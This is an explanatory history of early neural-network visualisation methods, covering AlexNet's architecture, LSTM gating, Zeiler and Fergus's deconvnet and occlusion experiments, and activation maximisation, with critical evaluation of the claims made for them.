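# Early methods for visualising what convolutional and recurrent networks learn

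## How convolutional and recurrent networks compute, and why their insides were hard to read

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights by working through examples and adjusting each weight slightly to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Reading a list of several million weights reveals almost nothing about what the network does with its input. Between late 2013 and 2016, researchers built the first widely used methods for finding this out, early work in the field now called interpretability. For networks that classify images, they made pictures of the patterns that activate one small part of the network. For networks that process text, one group coloured passages character by character according to a single number in the network's memory.

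The image methods apply to convolutional networks and the text methods to recurrent ones. Both designs consist of units. A unit, also called a neuron, is one number computed inside the network: a weighted sum of other numbers, plus a constant called the bias, passed through some simple function f. With inputs v₁, v₂ and so on, its value is

f(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b).

The designs differ in which numbers feed which units, and in which units share their weights.

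### The ImageNet network of 2012

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the standard example of a convolutional network, now usually known as AlexNet. It has eight layers of weights, with about 60 million weights and 650,000 units. It takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Its training images, about 1.2 million, came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by hand. A variant of the network won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of test images whose true label is not among the five most probable answers.) Much of the early visualisation work used this network or a close relative.

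The first five layers are convolutional. A filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, one for each colour value in a patch of the image 11 pixels on a side. The computer lays the block over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the light and dark parts of the patch line up with the positive and negative weights. The computer repeats this calculation across and down the whole image, moving the block four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. The grid of values one filter produces is called a feature map.

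On an image 227 pixels wide there are (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so each feature map has 55 × 55 entries. The 2012 paper gives the width as 224, which does not produce a whole number in this formula, but Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, fed their copy of the network 227 × 227 images. The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 feature maps with 290,400 values in total. It needs only 34,848 weights and 96 biases to do this because every position in a map shares the same filter. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace the design to the usually high correlation between nearby pixels, which makes small local filters sensible for images.

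Each value in a feature map then passes through the ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. ReLUs were attractive because they sped up training. In a test on a smaller network, Krizhevsky and colleagues reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh, an S-shaped function that was then a common choice. But ReLUs make it harder to work backwards from a unit's output to its cause, because an output of zero doesn't show how far below zero the sum was.

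Max pooling throws away more. After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers, the network divides each feature map into overlapping 3 × 3 windows, two steps apart, and keeps only the largest value in each. A 55 × 55 map shrinks to 27 × 27. Small shifts of the image now make less difference, but the pooled map no longer records which of the nine positions held the maximum, or what the other eight values were. (The first two layers also include a normalisation step that scales each value down when neighbouring feature maps are active at the same place.)

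From the second layer on, filters operate on feature maps instead of pixels. A second-layer filter covers 5 × 5 positions in 48 feature maps, so it has 1,200 weights. The first layer produces 96 maps, but Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network over two graphics processors, and each second-layer filter received only the maps on its own processor.

The part of the input that can affect a given unit is its receptive field. For a first-layer unit this is the 11 × 11 patch under the filter. Each further stage widens it by (k − 1) × j pixels, where k is the width of the stage's window and j is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring entries of the grid that the stage receives. Applied to the 2012 network, the rule gives these figures:

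| Stage | Window and stride | Feature maps and grid | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 96 of 55 × 55 | 11 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 96 of 27 × 27 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, stride 1 | 256 of 27 × 27 | 51 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 256 of 13 × 13 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 384 of 13 × 13 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 384 of 13 × 13 | 131 |
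| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 256 of 13 × 13 | 163 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | 256 of 6 × 6 | 195 |

The last figure agrees with the 195 pixels that Girshick and colleagues give for units at the top of the convolutional layers. Such a unit can respond to almost anything in the photograph, but pixels near the centre of its field affect it much more than those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off in a bell curve and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect.

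The remaining three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values from the last pooling stage feed 4,096 units, those feed another 4,096, and those feed 1,000 units, one per category. The first of these steps uses nearly 38 million weights, more than half of the network's total. Units in these layers are no longer arranged in a grid, so they have no position in the image.

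The final 1,000 values are the class scores. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If S_c is the score of category c, then

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S₁) + … + exp(S₁₀₀₀)).

The difference between score and probability matters for visualisation because a change to the image can raise P_c without raising S_c, by lowering the scores of the other 999 categories. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore worked with the scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

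### The gradient with respect to the weights, and with respect to the image

Training requires a measure of error. For classification, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when P is 0.5 and 4.6 when P is 0.01. A network that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 categories would have a loss of 6.9 on every image.

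The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes and everything else stays fixed. Training repeatedly computes this gradient on a new batch of images and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses batches of 128 images.

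Backpropagation computes all these sensitivities in one sweep from the output back to the input. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, set out the steps. Let a_j be the weighted sum inside unit j, and δ_j the rate at which the loss changes with a_j. The sweep starts at the output units, where δ follows directly from the loss. For an earlier unit j it uses the values already found for the units k that j feeds:

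δ_j = f′(a_j) × Σ_k δ_k w_kj.

Here w_kj is the weight from unit j to unit k, and f′ is the slope of the unit's function. The sensitivity to the weight from unit m to unit j is then δ_j times the value of unit m.

The sweep can also start from one class score or one hidden unit of a trained network, with the weights frozen, and continue down to the pixels. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number for each colour value of each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the chosen score or unit would rise if that colour value rose slightly. Most of the image methods use this gradient or a modification of it.

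Simonyan and colleagues explain the gradient using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S = w·I + b. The gradient of S with respect to the image I is w, and large entries of w mark the pixels that matter most to the score. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. The network's gradient therefore depends on the image, unlike the linear classifier's, which is always w.

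On the way down, each type of layer treats the signal differently:

- At a convolution, the signal passes through the same filter, flipped left to right and top to bottom.
- At a ReLU, the signal passes only where the input to the ReLU was positive on the way up. Elsewhere it becomes zero.
- At a max-pooling window, the whole signal goes to the position that held the maximum, and the other positions receive nothing.

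The ReLU rule matters because Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet, a procedure for projecting one activation back to pixels, differs from the gradient in how it handles ReLUs.

An input gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so a pixel with zero gradient may still affect the score if it changes by more. For example, a network with two input pixels might compute the score S = 2 × max(0, 3x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the score is 4 and the gradient is (6, −2), so brightening the first pixel slightly raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the score is zero and the gradient is (0, 0), but raising the first pixel past one third would switch the unit on.

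### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A convolutional network of this kind takes an input of fixed size and keeps nothing from one image to the next. Text arrives as a sequence of any length, and the right continuation may depend on something far back. A recurrent network handles this by passing a vector, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. Writing xₜ for the input at step t and hₜ for the hidden state, a plain recurrent network computes

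hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b).

The matrix Wₓ holds the weights applied to the input, and Wₕ holds the weights applied to the previous hidden state. The network uses the same two matrices at every step. The function tanh keeps every component of the new hidden state between −1 and 1. In a network with several layers, each layer above the first takes the hidden state of the layer below as its input.

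If we draw a recurrent network unrolled, with a copy of the network for each time step, it looks like an ordinary deep network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. Backpropagation works on the unrolled network as it does on any other, and is here called backpropagation through time.

Reusing the same weights at every step causes problems in training. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden unit, linked to itself by one weight. The effect of an input on the output many steps later shrinks or grows exponentially with the gap, depending on whether the weight's absolute value is below or above one. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps. With 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. Capping the size of the gradient controls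 explosion fairly well. Vanishing is worse because it leaves almost no signal for learning long-range connections.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997 to get round this. An LSTM keeps a second vector, the memory c, next to the hidden state h. One component of c is a cell. Access to the cells goes through gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal and so determine how much of it passes. In the form that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used, the network computes four vectors at each step, all from the current input and the previous hidden state. Here [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] means the two vectors joined end to end, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1:

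- input gate: i = σ(W_i [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_i)
- forget gate: f = σ(W_f [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_f)
- output gate: o = σ(W_o [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_o)
- candidate: g = tanh(W_g [xₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b_g)

From these it updates the memory and then the hidden state, multiplying component by component (⊙):

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The candidate g is the new content, between −1 and 1 for each cell. The input gate sets how much of that content enters the cell. The forget gate sets how much of the old value stays, so 1 keeps all of it and 0 erases it. The output gate sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state, and the cell affects the next layer and the next time step's gates only through that state. A cell can therefore hold a value for a long time without it appearing in the hidden state. Since c can exceed 1, a cell can also accumulate, and it acts as a counter if a fixed amount is added at every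 step.

The first LSTM had no forget gate, so old content always stayed in full. Gers and colleagues added one in 2000 to let a network clear its memory during long runs. Some later versions, including the one in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013), also feed the memory itself into the gates.

The LSTM mainly reduces vanishing gradients by using addition to update c. Along the direct path from one memory vector to the next, backpropagation multiplies the signal only by the forget gate, with no weight matrix or tanh involved. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 37 per cent of the signal survives 100 steps, but almost none survives if it stays at 0.5.

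A cell could track whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening quotation mark, the input gate opens and the cell takes a value near 1. During the quotation, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value persists. At the closing mark, the forget gate drops to 0 and the cell empties. Karpathy and colleagues call choosing such weights by hand a simple exercise. Nobody knew whether ordinary training on ordinary text would produce them until 2015, when Karpathy's group found cells of roughly this kind in trained networks.

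### Predicting text one character at a time

Those networks were character-level language models, which are trained to predict the next character of a text. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. The vocabulary is also small. The copy of *War and Peace* that Karpathy and colleagues used contains 87 distinct characters, whereas Graves notes that a realistic model of whole words may need more than 100,000 entries. Graves found characters more interesting for generating text because a network that writes letter by letter can invent words. Characters appealed to Karpathy and colleagues because quotation marks, brackets and line breaks are clear examples of long-range structure that a reader can check by eye.

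Each character enters as a vector of 87 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks the character. Multiplying the top hidden state by another weight matrix gives 87 scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The loss is again cross-entropy, −log P of the character that came next, averaged over the text. Assigning equal probability to all 87 characters would give a loss of ln 87 = 4.47. Graves reports the same quantity in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms, and dividing a natural-log figure by 0.693 converts it to bits.

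In principle, backpropagation through time should run from each prediction back to the first character of the text. That is impractical for a novel of three million characters, so researchers limit how far back it runs. Karpathy and colleagues unrolled their networks for 100 steps. Graves split his Wikipedia training text into sequences of 100 bytes and sent errors back only to the start of each sequence, but he reset the hidden state and the memory only once every 100 sequences. His network could therefore use up to 10,000 characters of earlier text for each prediction.

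This truncation limits how far back the training signal reaches, but not how long the network can retain information. Information from 200 characters back can still be in a cell and affect the prediction. But the truncated gradient cannot trace an error at character 200 to something the network failed to store at character 1 and adjust the weights accordingly. A cell that tracks something for more than 100 characters must therefore have learned to do so on shorter stretches.

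### What researchers could and could not see in 2013

The first-layer filters of an image network were already easy to interpret. A filter has one weight for each colour value in an 11 × 11 patch, so it can be viewed as a tiny colour image, and researchers routinely printed all 96 in a grid. The images show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. Girshick and colleagues describe these filters as easy to understand and the later layers as "more challenging".

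Second-layer filters are harder to read. Each is 5 × 5 × 48, and its 48 channels are the outputs of first-layer filters after a ReLU, normalisation and pooling, rather than colours. One could print a filter as 48 small grey squares, but to understand them a reader would have to mentally combine 48 edge and colour detectors at 25 positions each, and allow for what the ReLU and pooling had removed. By the fifth layer this is hopeless. The weights of an LSTM are even harder to interpret. Those that multiply the input at least correspond to particular characters, but the rest connect components of the hidden state to gates and candidates, and nobody knows in advance what those components mean.

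Zeiler and Fergus wrote that visualising features was common practice but mostly stopped at the first layer, and that there was "little insight" into how large convolutional networks worked or why they did so well. They called this "deeply unsatisfactory" as science. Without such insight, the search for better designs also came down to trial and error. Two years later, Karpathy and colleagues similarly objected that earlier comparisons of recurrent designs had looked only at the final loss on test data.

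A test score cannot settle such questions, because very different ways of reaching an answer can produce the same score. Zeiler and Fergus raised the case of a classifier that names an object correctly from its surroundings. If nearly all the dogs in a collection of photographs stand on grass, a network that detects dogs and one that detects grass may do almost equally well on both the training and test images.

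## The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 to 2014

In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, both at New York University, published a method that produces a picture showing which part of a photograph activates a unit in a trained network, and which pattern in that part does so. A researcher needs this information to tell a dog detector from a grass detector. The method starts from a single value inside the network and works backwards through the layers to the pixels. The picture is mostly blank, with edges and textures only in the places that contributed to the chosen value.

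Zeiler and Fergus called the backward half of the procedure a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, after an earlier design. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues had used such networks in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010) to learn features from unlabelled images, by rebuilding each image from a small number of learned patterns. *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) then presented the multi-layered version that the 2013 method builds on. The 2013 deconvnet took its filters from the convolutional network under study and served only to probe that network, without learning anything itself.

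### From one activation back to the pixels

The deconvnet approximately reverses the filtering, ReLU and pooling of each convolutional layer, starting with the pooling:

1. Run an image through the network and keep all the feature maps. In every max-pooling window, also record which position held the maximum. These recorded positions are the switches.
2. Pick one activation, such as the largest value in one feature map of the fifth layer, and set every other value in that layer to zero.
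3. Unpool. Put each pooled value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify. Apply the ReLU to the result, so that any negative values become zero.
5. Filter. Apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, flipped as in backpropagation. On the way up a filter combined many maps into one, and the transposed filter spreads one map back over the many.
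6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Where a layer has no pooling, skip step 3.

In a small example, the input is a row of four pixels with brightness (1, 3, 0, 2), and the network has a single filter, (1, −1), which subtracts from each pixel the one to its right. The three outputs are 1 − 3 = −2, 3 − 0 = 3 and 0 − 2 = −2. The ReLU turns (−2, 3, −2) into (0, 3, 0). Pooling over all three positions keeps the 3, and the switch records that it came from the second position.

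On the way back, unpooling restores (0, 3, 0), and the ReLU changes nothing because no value is negative. The transposed filter then places 3 × (1, −1) at the second and third pixels, which gives (0, 3, −3, 0). This picture shows an edge between a bright second pixel and a dark third one. The first and fourth pixels are blank because they did not contribute to the chosen value. The picture shows the filter's pattern, drawn where the filter responded and scaled by the strength of the response. It is not a copy of the input, in which the third pixel was 0 rather than −3. In a deeper network, the picture combines such patterns from many filters.

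The example also shows how much the reconstruction depends on the switch. Without it, we would know that the filter had found an edge but not where. If we shared the 3 equally among the three positions, as (1, 1, 1), the transposed filter would give (1, 0, 0, −1), which no longer shows the edge.

The backward ReLU has an effect only in networks with more than one layer. Suppose the four input numbers were a feature map from an earlier layer. The next ReLU on the way down would turn (0, 3, −3, 0) into (0, 3, 0, 0). The −3 showed that the unit responds more strongly when the third value is lower, and the deconvnet discards this information. Zeiler and Fergus justified the step by pointing out that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so their reconstructions should not be negative either.

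Backpropagation, by contrast, blocks the signal at a ReLU wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. In the version published at a computer vision conference in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus noted that their procedure otherwise closely resembles backpropagation from a single activation, except that it omits the normalisation steps. They added in a footnote that they had also tried backpropagation's rule for blocking the signal and found the pictures "significantly less clear". Clarity is a fair reason to prefer one picture to another when people will be looking at them, but a clearer picture does not necessarily show more accurately what the network computed.

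### What the pictures showed at each layer

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to an eight-layer network similar to the 2012 one. They had trained it for 70 epochs (passes through the training images), which took about 12 days on one graphics card. For each feature map, they found the nine strongest activations in the validation images and projected each one down to pixels separately. They printed the nine pictures in a block, beside the image patches that had produced the activations. Unlike a single picture, a block of nine gives some idea of how much the input can vary while the map still responds strongly.

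The second-layer pictures contained corners and combinations of edges and colours. The third-layer pictures contained textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text. Fourth-layer maps were more specific to particular kinds of object. One responded to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. The fifth-layer pictures showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a range of poses.

Researchers could already find the image patches that activate a unit most strongly, and Girshick's group had published collections of them, but most of a patch may be irrelevant to the unit. By the receptive-field rule given earlier, a fifth-layer unit in this network can depend on a square 139 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. For one fifth-layer map, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, since each had a different object in the foreground. Anyone with only the patches would probably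 have looked for something the objects shared. The nine deconvnet pictures left out the objects and contained the grass behind them.

So the network computed something about grass. The picture doesn't show whether the network used grass to recognise dogs or anything else, and Zeiler and Fergus did not remove this map to see which labels changed.

Zeiler and Fergus also found some quantitative support for the progression from edges to objects. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer in turn to sort the photographs of Caltech-256, an older collection with 256 categories. With 60 training images per category, accuracy was 24.6 per cent using the first layer, 39.6 using the second, 46.0 using the third, 51.3 using the fourth, 65.6 using the fifth and 71.7 using the seventh. Later layers therefore hold information that is more useful for telling objects apart. On the smaller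 Caltech-101, the rise stopped at the fifth layer, with 86.2 per cent against 85.5 for the seventh. Because these scores measure whole layers, they can't confirm that a particular map detects dogs' faces.

The features were also useful for other tasks. With a new softmax layer, the full network reached 74.2 per cent on Caltech-256, compared with 55.2 for the best earlier method and 38.8 for a network of the same design trained only on the Caltech images. The results were weaker on PASCAL 2012, whose images are full scenes that often contain several objects. There the network averaged 79.0 per cent and the leading method 82.2.

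Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs by increasing amounts and measured how much the feature vectors changed. Small transformations had a large effect on the first layer and a much smaller one on the seventh. The probability of the correct label was stable when the image was shifted or enlarged, but generally not when it was rotated, except for an image of an entertainment centre, which looks much the same after some rotations.

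Zeiler and Fergus also followed the features through training, projecting the strongest activation of randomly chosen maps at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64. The lower layers settled within a few epochs. The upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs, which they took as a reason to train until the network has fully converged. Some pictures changed abruptly because a different training image had come to produce the strongest activation, so a sudden change in a picture does not necessarily mean that the weights changed suddenly.

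### Did the pictures lead to a better network?

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to use the pictures to design networks as well as understand them. They had retrained the 2012 architecture and matched its published error to within 0.1 percentage points. When they visualised its first two layers, they found faults. The first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and some were "dead", with no distinct pattern. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of 4.

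Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to follow a fine pattern. Suppose an image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. As a filter tuned to such stripes slides over them, its output rises and falls every 5 pixels. If the filter moves 4 pixels at a time, each sample falls at a slightly earlier point in the cycle than the last, and the recorded values form a wave that repeats every 20 pixels. The second layer receives a coarse pattern that was not in the image. At a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to follow the stripes.

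To address these problems, Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and cut the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinct, fewer were dead, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared. The top-5 validation error of a single network fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent.

This became a standard example of how visualisation can be useful. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) retell it in their survey, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, and conclude that visualisation can be "effectively applied in CNN analysis and further optimization". The new network became known as ZFNet.

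The two networks also differed beyond the first layer. The new one used a stride of 2 in its second layer, compared with 1 in the 2012 design. It also had full connections between feature maps in layers 3 to 5, while the 2012 design, which was split over two processors, left some out. Comparing them therefore does not separate the effects of these changes.

Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), describes another network that makes the doubt more serious. It kept the 11 × 11 filters and the stride of 4, which the pictures had supposedly shown to be faulty. It also had full connections, and many more feature maps in layers 3 to 5. Its error was 16.4 per cent, slightly lower than that of the network with the repaired first layer.

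| Network | First-layer filters | Feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5 | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 design, retrained | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 384, 384, 256 | 18.1% |
| Repaired first layer | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 384, 384, 256 | 16.5% |
| Thesis network | 11 × 11, stride 4 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 16.4% |
| Repaired first layer and more maps | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 16.0% |

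The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both networks have full connections and the same number of maps in layers 3 to 5. They differ mainly in the first two layers, and their errors differ by 0.4 percentage points, a quarter of the 1.6 points usually quoted. None of these figures comes with a measure of how much the error varies when the same network is retrained, so even the 0.4-point difference is uncertain.

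Zeiler and Fergus did not always credit the visualisations with leading them to better architectures. In the abstract dated 12 November 2013, they introduced the visualisation technique, then an ablation study, and wrote that "this enables us to find model architectures" better than the 2012 one. The thesis has nearly the same wording. In the 2014 conference version, they credited the visualisations, "used in a diagnostic role", with leading to the better architectures.

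In the ablation study, Zeiler and Fergus removed or resized layers and retrained the network from scratch. Removing the third and fourth layers of the 2012 design raised its top-5 error from 18.1 to 22.1 per cent, and removing both of the large fully connected layers raised it to 22.4. They called these increases small, though each is more than twice the gain they reported for the new design. Removing all four layers raised the error to 50.1 per cent, which they took as evidence that depth matters more than any one part. This kind of trial, which required no visualisation, showed the benefit of more maps in the middle layers.

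Even if the smaller stride did help, the reason may have had little to do with aliasing. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, trained a close copy of the 2012 network on images of different sizes. Accuracy improved with larger images, but most of the benefit disappeared when they adjusted the first layer's filters and stride to keep the first pooled map the same size. They concluded that larger images help mainly because they give the deeper layers larger maps, and much less because they show finer detail. They also said that reducing a stride has roughly the same effect as enlarging the image.

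This explanation fits the new network only partly. Its smaller stride enlarged the first pooled map from 27 × 27 to 55 × 55, but the stride of 2 in the second layer reduced the size again, so the third, fourth and fifth layers worked on 13 × 13 maps, as in 2012. Any advantage from larger maps must therefore have arisen in the first two layers. Testing this would require changing the filter size, the two strides and the connections one at a time, and Zeiler and Fergus did not report such experiments.

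The pictures drew attention to an oddity in the second layer that no test score would have revealed, and the change it prompted probably helped a little. The faults in the first layer could be seen without a deconvnet, by printing the filters. The repaired network did not lead for long. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus's entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 13.5 per cent and lost to an entry that Zeiler submitted under the name Clarifai, which had 11.7 per cent. A year later the much deeper networks of *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reached 6.8 per cent.

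### Covering parts of the image

A deconvnet picture is meant to show which part of an image produced an activation. If it is correct, covering that part should reduce the activation. To test this, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded, at each position, the probability of the correct label and the total activation of the fifth-layer map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

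They published three examples in the paper:

- In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball".
- In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct label fell most when the square covered the wheel.
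- In a photograph of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest map responded to faces, while the label depended mostly on the dog.

In each case the map's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture. Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other pictures as well. The test is good evidence that the pictures put the pattern in the right place, but weaker evidence that they draw the right pattern, because a plain outline around the same region would have passed equally well.

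In the car and hound examples, the feature map with the strongest activation was not the one that mattered most for the label, so a striking picture of a feature can't be taken as the reason for the network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the hound result to the classifier's use of several feature maps.

The test was also meant to find out whether the network recognises objects or relies on their surroundings. The probability of the correct label fell when the square covered the object, and Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network is "not just using broad scene context". That seems right for these three photographs, but three is very few for a network with 1,000 categories, and some categories may depend on background far more than others.

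Occlusion works on any architecture because it requires only changing the input and reading the output. However, the grey square can mislead. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, and a uniform square adds four of them to the image. In their experiments, the colour of the square affected which regions appeared important. They therefore let users choose the colour or fill the square with random pixel values, an idea they took from Zhou and colleagues. Random values make the square less likely to introduce a new feature.

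### Matching the eyes and noses of five dogs

Unlike many older recognition systems, a convolutional network has no explicit mechanism for matching parts, such as the left eye in one face with the left eye in another. Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to test whether it might learn to match parts anyway.

They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, for example the left eye. For photograph i, let x_i be the feature vector of a given layer for the original image and x̃_i the vector for the masked one. The difference

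ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

records what the mask did to each feature. They kept only the signs of these differences, and for every pair of photographs measured how often the signs disagreed. A low score means that hiding the left eye changes the features in much the same way whichever dog it belongs to.

At the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for masks over random regions. At the seventh layer, the difference nearly disappeared: the face parts scored 0.068 to 0.069 and random regions 0.073. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the fifth layer establishes "some degree of correspondence". They suggested that the upper layers might distinguish between breeds.

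The five photographs give only ten pairs to compare. The scores for the nose and for random regions both have a margin of ±0.017, and their ranges overlap. The ranges for the eyes do not overlap with the random one. The difference could also come from the position of the masks. The fifth layer preserves spatial information, and in photographs of dogs facing the camera the left eyes are likely to be in similar places. If the random masks fell in different places from one photograph to the next, they would alter different parts of the feature maps and score worse for that reason alone. A fairer control would have put the random mask at the same position in all five photographs. The 2014 conference version omits this experiment.

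### Limits that follow from the design

Each deconvnet picture is specific to one image, because the switches that determine where each piece of the pattern goes come from that image's forward pass. Zeiler demonstrates this in his thesis with a smaller network that picked pooling positions at random during training, with larger activations more likely to be chosen. He projected the third-layer activations for a picture of a horse back to pixels. The horse's outline survived with small distortions when he chose the switch positions in the same way, but almost all the structure disappeared when he chose them uniformly at random, especially in the lower layers.

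The pictures therefore owe much of their recognisability to the stored layout of the original photograph, and later researchers tested how far such pictures simply redraw their input. Because the method depends on this layout, it can only show what a feature map responded to in a particular image, and a reader has to generalise from the nine examples to judge what the map detects.

Those nine activations are extreme cases. A fifth-layer map has 13 × 13 = 169 values for each image, or about 8.5 million for the 50,000 validation images, so the nine strongest are roughly one in a million. A map whose strongest activations all come from dogs' faces might respond moderately to many other things, and these moderate responses also feed into the next layer.

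In the conference version, Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledged that the method shows only one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. If the network represents something by a combination of several maps, pictures of the individual maps may not reveal it.

The published blocks show a random subset of the feature maps in each layer, which guards against showing only the prettiest examples. But Zeiler and Fergus did not report what share of the maps had a pattern a person could name, so a reader can't tell whether the dog faces and keyboards are typical of their layers.

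Zeiler and Fergus named the feature maps by looking at the pictures. Nobody measured how often a map described as a dog-face detector responded to dogs' faces and how often to other things, or asked people who had not seen the descriptions to supply their own. Such interpretations can easily go too far. For example, Zeiler remarked in his thesis that the pictures contain little of the background, "since it is irrelevant to predicting the class", but one of the maps shown in the paper, from a closely related network, responded to background grass.

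## Gradient pictures and synthesised images, 2009 to 2016

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues in Montreal (2009) described a method they named activation maximisation. It starts from random pixels and changes them step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. It doesn't need a photograph, whereas each deconvnet picture that Zeiler and Fergus made four years later depends on a particular one. Most of the synthesised images of the next seven years came from some version of activation maximisation.

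At each step the computer follows the gradient of the unit with respect to the pixels. A researcher can also leave a photograph unchanged and display that gradient as a saliency map.

### Building an input for a single unit

Erhan and colleagues first considered collecting the training images that activate a unit most. But they had no rule for how many to collect or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each image mattered. They therefore treated the task as an optimisation problem. If h(x) is the weighted sum inside the unit for an input x, they looked for

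x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and ρ is the average length of the training images. Without this constraint the problem may have no solution. The sum inside a first-layer unit is w·x + b, and doubling the contrast of an input doubles w·x, so the sum can grow without limit. With the length fixed, the best input for such a unit is ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of its filter. In the first layer, activation maximisation therefore gives the same pictures as printing the filters, which researchers already did, but unlike printing it also works in higher layers.

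The search starts with random pixel values between 0 and 1. It then repeatedly moves the pixels a small step along the gradient of h and rescales the result to length ρ, until h hardly rises any more.

The networks were small, with three hidden layers, and were trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. The third-layer pictures for digits looked like pseudo-digits, and those for natural patches included corners. The group ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and most searches ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's response could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and recorded how the other units in the layer responded. The unit that the pattern was made for usually responded most strongly.

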